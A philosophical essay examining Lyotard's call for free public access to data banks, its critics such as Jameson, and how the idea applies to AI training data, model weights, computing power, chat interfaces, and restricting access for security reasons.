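Yverdon is further evidence against giving Lyotard much of the credit. The town had promised its citizens access to all data before his book came out, and he learned of it from a magazine. This fits Shalizi's view that the proposal was ordinary futurology for its time. Shalizi groups the book with Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) and John Wicklein's *The Electronic Nightmare* (1981), and finds what Lyotard meant mostly acceptable because it was commonplace. If the idea was that common, later campaigners could easily have reached it without reading Lyotard. But the comparison with *The Shockwave Rider* is a little unfair to Lyotard's endnote, because Brunner's hero just opens the secret files, while the town council and the lawyers Lyotard cites were trying to work out who should see what.

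Shalizi also points out that Lyotard seems to have been wrong to predict that knowledge nobody could translate for computers would be abandoned. Computers proved able to store and find text and pictures without representing their meaning, largely by matching words and following links. Libraries could therefore put scanned letters and parish registers online more or less as they were, which gave the public access to a good deal of material that Lyotard's forecast implied would be lost.

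Some writers on technology acknowledge a debt to Lyotard, but mostly to his opening chapters. Hall draws on his account of how knowledge separates from the knower and becomes a commodity. Krzykawski's *Pour un nouveau rapport sur le savoir à l'âge de l'automatisation* (2021) quotes a late text in which Stiegler credits Lyotard with foreseeing, better than anyone, how knowledge would turn into information. Stiegler doesn't mention Lyotard in the interview on open data, and Berry's bibliography contains nothing by him. The call for free access does appear in The Next Layer's *Notes on "The Postmodern Condition, A Report on Knowledge"*. The writer finds Lyotard's claims about data banks exciting, but objects that multinational science publishers own the information and control access to it.

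## Ownership of information and control over AI

Fredric Jameson objected to free access in his foreword to the 1984 translation of Lyotard's book, so many English readers met the objection before the idea itself. Jameson saw the appeal of Lyotard's unruly picture of science. But he thought that the question of who owns and controls the data banks came back in the last pages "with a vengeance", and that "the dystopian prospect of a global private monopoly of information" weighed heavily against the pleasure of upsetting rules. He regarded this monopoly as private property like any other, and thought that well-meaning experts wouldn't reform it and only "genuinely political" action could challenge it.

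In a note, Jameson adds that Habermas has the same problem, since there is no reason to think that peaceful evolution or rational persuasion would weaken the multinationals' control of information. The comparison is awkward for Lyotard, who spends much of his last chapter attacking Habermas's faith in argument. It also draws attention to Lyotard's failure to say who should carry out his order to "give the public free access."

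People can easily confuse access with ownership when the owner is generous. Suppose a rich family owns a library and lets anyone use it for free six days a week. Visitors can read every book as easily as the family can, but the family can close the library next month or quietly remove the books about the mine that made its money. The family also decides what to buy, so the library may never have had a book on miners' lung disease. Readers can complain, but they have no say in these decisions.

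Residents would be better off if the town owned the library, because they could vote out a council that closed it or bought the wrong books. If they copied the books, they would still have the copies under any hostile owner, but they would gain no say over what the library bought next.

Lyotard had asked who would decide which data IBM's satellites could carry, so he was aware of the owner's power, as Jameson grants. But his proposal mentions only access, so a family-owned library would satisfy it for as long as the family let the public in.

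Jameson also doubts Lyotard's hope that a steady supply of new ideas would resist the rule of efficiency. Capitalism already depends on constant change, as Marx pointed out in the *Communist Manifesto*, and the excitement of novelty may be one of the rewards that sustain it. Lyotard partly answers this objection by distinguishing paralogy from innovation, which the system commands or at least uses to become more efficient. But he admits that paralogy often turns into innovation, and doesn't see this as a problem for his argument.

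Free access is more complicated if companies own the data banks. An amateur who reads a firm's published tests of alloys may notice a combination that the firm's metallurgists missed. The firm will probably make the money from that discovery because it owns the foundry.

### Whether a new owner would help

Lyotard has a possible reply to Jameson on page 66, where he says he isn't proposing a "pure" alternative to the system, because everyone knew by the end of the 1970s that such an alternative would come to resemble the system it replaced. He had reason to think so, since his old group, Socialisme ou Barbarie, had spent years analysing the bureaucracies of Eastern Europe, where the state had taken over the factories and the workers still took orders. A ministry that seized IBM's data banks could close them to the public as easily as IBM could.

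This is a fair warning to anyone who expects nationalization to settle the matter, but I doubt it answers Jameson. A town can buy a library, and a parliament can require a company to keep certain records open, without abolishing capitalism. France had just opened its administrative documents by law. Somebody has to compel the owners, and Lyotard's distrust of grand alternatives doesn't justify leaving out a modest law.

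Jameson is vague too. He doesn't explain what genuinely political action would consist of, or why a movement strong enough to break a monopoly would then give everyone access to the data.

Lyotard's premise may also be out of date. *System Failure (?)*, an article that looks back at the book a century after his birth, presents him as a pessimist who saw no alternative left to the liberal, democratic and capitalist "System". It uses his own method of reading events as "signs of history" to argue that recent events have exposed fault lines too large for anyone to hold this view now. If the article is right, his case against alternatives is weaker, but whatever replaced the System might still not open the data banks.

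### Readers of the closing proposal

Few critics discuss the proposal. Early attacks on the book mostly concerned other things, such as its neglect of forces outside language or its supposedly naive liberal pluralism. Mark Poster, an American historian of media, came closer in *The Mode of Information* (1990), which covers databases as well as Lyotard's view of computing. Poster thought that a database's rigid categories help define who is normal and who is deviant. If so, a woman with access to her local authority's database could find out that it classes her as a "problem tenant", but access would not remove that label.

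*Who Knows?*, an essay in the journal *Ctrl-Z*, discusses the proposal at more length. It calls the ending of Lyotard's book "quasi-utopian" and perfect information a fantasy. Access has grown enormously since 1979, and one result is a shortage of attention. So much appears online that even a specialist can't read everything in her own field. She can never be certain that her new idea is new, because no search can prove that an earlier article on it doesn't exist.

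The essay is right about perfect information, but this matters less for public access. A tenant who wants the safety inspection of his own building needs to be able to find that one file, not to know everything ever published.

*Who Knows?* also connects attention with Jameson's theme of ownership. When there is too much to read, an owner can leave every document open and still have great influence by choosing which ones people see first. In the French master's thesis *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*, Vanvlasselaer (2025) cites a statistic that people had searched for fewer than 10 percent of the videos they watched on YouTube and reached the rest through suggestions or from other sites.

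Grebowicz (2007) raises a different doubt in *Standpoint Theory and the Possibility of Justice*, using Lyotard's ideas to argue that democratizing knowledge may bring people closer to terror than to justice. The claim makes sense if people can join a discussion only on somebody else's terms. A planning inquiry, for example, might open its files and hearings to everyone but accept only measurements as evidence. A villager who believes that the river is sacred could attend every session without having her belief considered. Grebowicz wants theorists to treat politics itself as something in dispute. Closing the files would hardly help the villager, though, and open files at least let her see what the inquiry chose to measure.

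### Lyotard in writing about AI

Writers who apply Lyotard to AI tend to use his opening diagnosis or his later books. Vanvlasselaer, who uses the diagnosis, quotes Lyotard's forecast about knowledge that machines can't handle and observes that people have stored knowledge outside their heads since they began to write. He thinks Lyotard's real foresight was that knowledge would become one of the main prizes of economic competition. He also thinks large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing, take this further because they absorb engineers' technical knowledge as well.

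Vanvlasselaer looks for a remedy in the work of Stiegler and Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Ostrom set out eight principles that help communities share a resource without exhausting it. Vanvlasselaer compares them with the rules of Wikipedia and arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals publish them. He admits that the principles fit poorly in places. For instance, moderators can't permanently ban an anonymous user. And unlike a pasture, which herders can overgraze, an encyclopedia doesn't wear out with use, though it declines when people stop contributing.

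He supplies something Lyotard left out, though he doesn't derive any of this from Lyotard's last page. One of Ostrom's principles is that users should take part in changing the rules, which is very close to what Lyotard wanted his groups to do. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy and republish the text, so if the owners closed the site, others could put the encyclopedia back online.

Krzykawski rereads the book for an age of automation. He credits Lyotard with foreseeing automated administration, but regrets that Lyotard obscured this insight with the "very vague" idea of language games. Krzykawski wants societies of people who know enough to undo automation where they need to. He doesn't discuss free access.

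Yuk Hui and Pieter Lemmens edited the centenary issue of Technophany, which appeared on 25 August 2026. In their summary, they list the differend, infancy, the inhuman, performativity and technics as the concepts that could help people think about AI and other upheavals, but they don't mention the data banks. Franziska Aigner's article is about Heidegger, Stiegler and the forgetting of technology, and Anna De Martino's is about maps.

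Papers on AI most often take up Lyotard's idea of the "inhuman". *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* uses it to discuss the view that humans and machines long ago stopped differing in logical thinking. *Rethinking Human-Centered AI* uses it to criticize the slogan of "human-centred" AI for relying on too narrow an idea of the human, and calls for designers to take account of vulnerability and novelty. These are reasonable subjects, but they have little to do with who may use the machines.

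### Four kinds of access to an AI model

Lyotard wrote nothing about today's language models, so anyone who applies his proposal to them has to decide what corresponds to the data bank. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) places a language model between an immense archive of human writing and the people who interpret and check the model's output. In its description, the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, have statistically absorbed the forms of that writing. Unlike a legal data bank, which returns stored rulings, a language model composes its answers and can produce a ruling that no court ever gave.

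The training data is the closest thing to what Lyotard had in mind. With access to it, people could check what a model had learned from and what was missing, though they still wouldn't have a working model. A Breton speaker could find out how little Breton the data contained, and a novelist could look for her own books. The developer can refuse to publish the data, and copyright holders may be able to block publication. There are also good reasons to keep parts of it closed, because it may include personal details of the kind that made Yverdon's promise of "all data" awkward.

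Downloading a model's weights is more like copying a book. The user can run the model on her own machine and alter it, and the company can't take it back, although it can stop releasing new versions. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. A residents' association that wants help with a planning document would hardly notice the difference, but a hospital defending its network against someone with the newest model might. Weights are also very hard to read, so having them doesn't reveal what the training data contained or why the model answered as it did.

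Companies can release weights out of self-interest. Lyotard remarks that administrators liked the liberal promise of telematics because it would create new tensions in the system and so improve its performance. An AI company may similarly gain when outsiders find faults in its model and build tools around it. On this view, it will keep releasing weights for as long as it benefits from doing so.

Computing power is the hardest of the four to share. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and most home computers cannot run a large one. The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and their equipment. Lyotard's "No money, no proof" applies here. A public that held all the data and weights would still have to rent machines from companies like these, which could raise the price or end the contract.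 A state could build a public computing centre, but it could then refuse people access.

Lyotard's claim that knowledge is inexhaustible doesn't apply to computing power. Two groups can't use the same hour on the same chip, so somebody has to decide who goes first. Ostrom worked out her principles for resources that people can use up, so they probably suit a shared computing centre better than they suit Wikipedia.

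Most people use AI through an interface, such as a chat page. This kind of access helps more people than any other kind on the list, since someone with no training can ask what a flood map means for her street. It is also the easiest to withdraw, because the company can close an account or change the model overnight. The company can also see the questions people ask.

A company can also offer different versions of a model to different people. It might give the public a version that refuses certain questions about computer security, and let selected organizations apply for one without that limit. This would be fairly close to the flows of knowledge that Lyotard imagined decision makers reserving for themselves, even if the company's reason was safety.

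I suspect Lyotard's debating groups would get most of what they needed from the weights of a good model and a public computer to run it on. They would also need enough of the training data to judge what the model was likely to get wrong. If they had only an interface, they would depend on the owner's permission, and the archive alone would be more than anyone could read.

### The case for restricting access

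Suppose two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, separately find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They tell their government before they tell the public. They don't name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

Publishing everything at once would be reckless, because banks and hospitals need time to replace their cryptography, while a thief could start work as soon as he understood how to break it. Lyotard assumed that everyone can gain from knowledge, but someone who learns to read other people's messages gains at their expense. Publication could also expose private records, and so make terror in Lyotard's sense easier.

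The companies could still say which newer standards are unaffected, which is what most people need to know. A hospital's technicians would then know what to switch to, even if they didn't know what was broken.

Companies already restrict some models for such reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability.

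But restricting access lets companies and governments decide who knows. In the cryptography case, two companies decide who hears first, and the government they tell decides whom to brief next. Everyone else has to trust them. A hospital in Nairobi can't find out whether its records are at risk, and an independent cryptographer can't test the claim that there is no immediate threat.

I wouldn't call this terror, because nobody has threatened to shut critics out. It would come closer if officials started dismissing objections to their policies because the objectors hadn't seen the evidence.

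The danger justifies a delay, but it doesn't follow that the companies alone should decide how long it lasts. They could set a date for publication, or let cryptographers from several countries examine the methods in confidence. Lyotard wanted the parties to an agreement to be able to cancel it. The hospitals and banks that depend on this cryptography have no part in the decision to withhold the methods, so his rule wouldn't let them reverse it.
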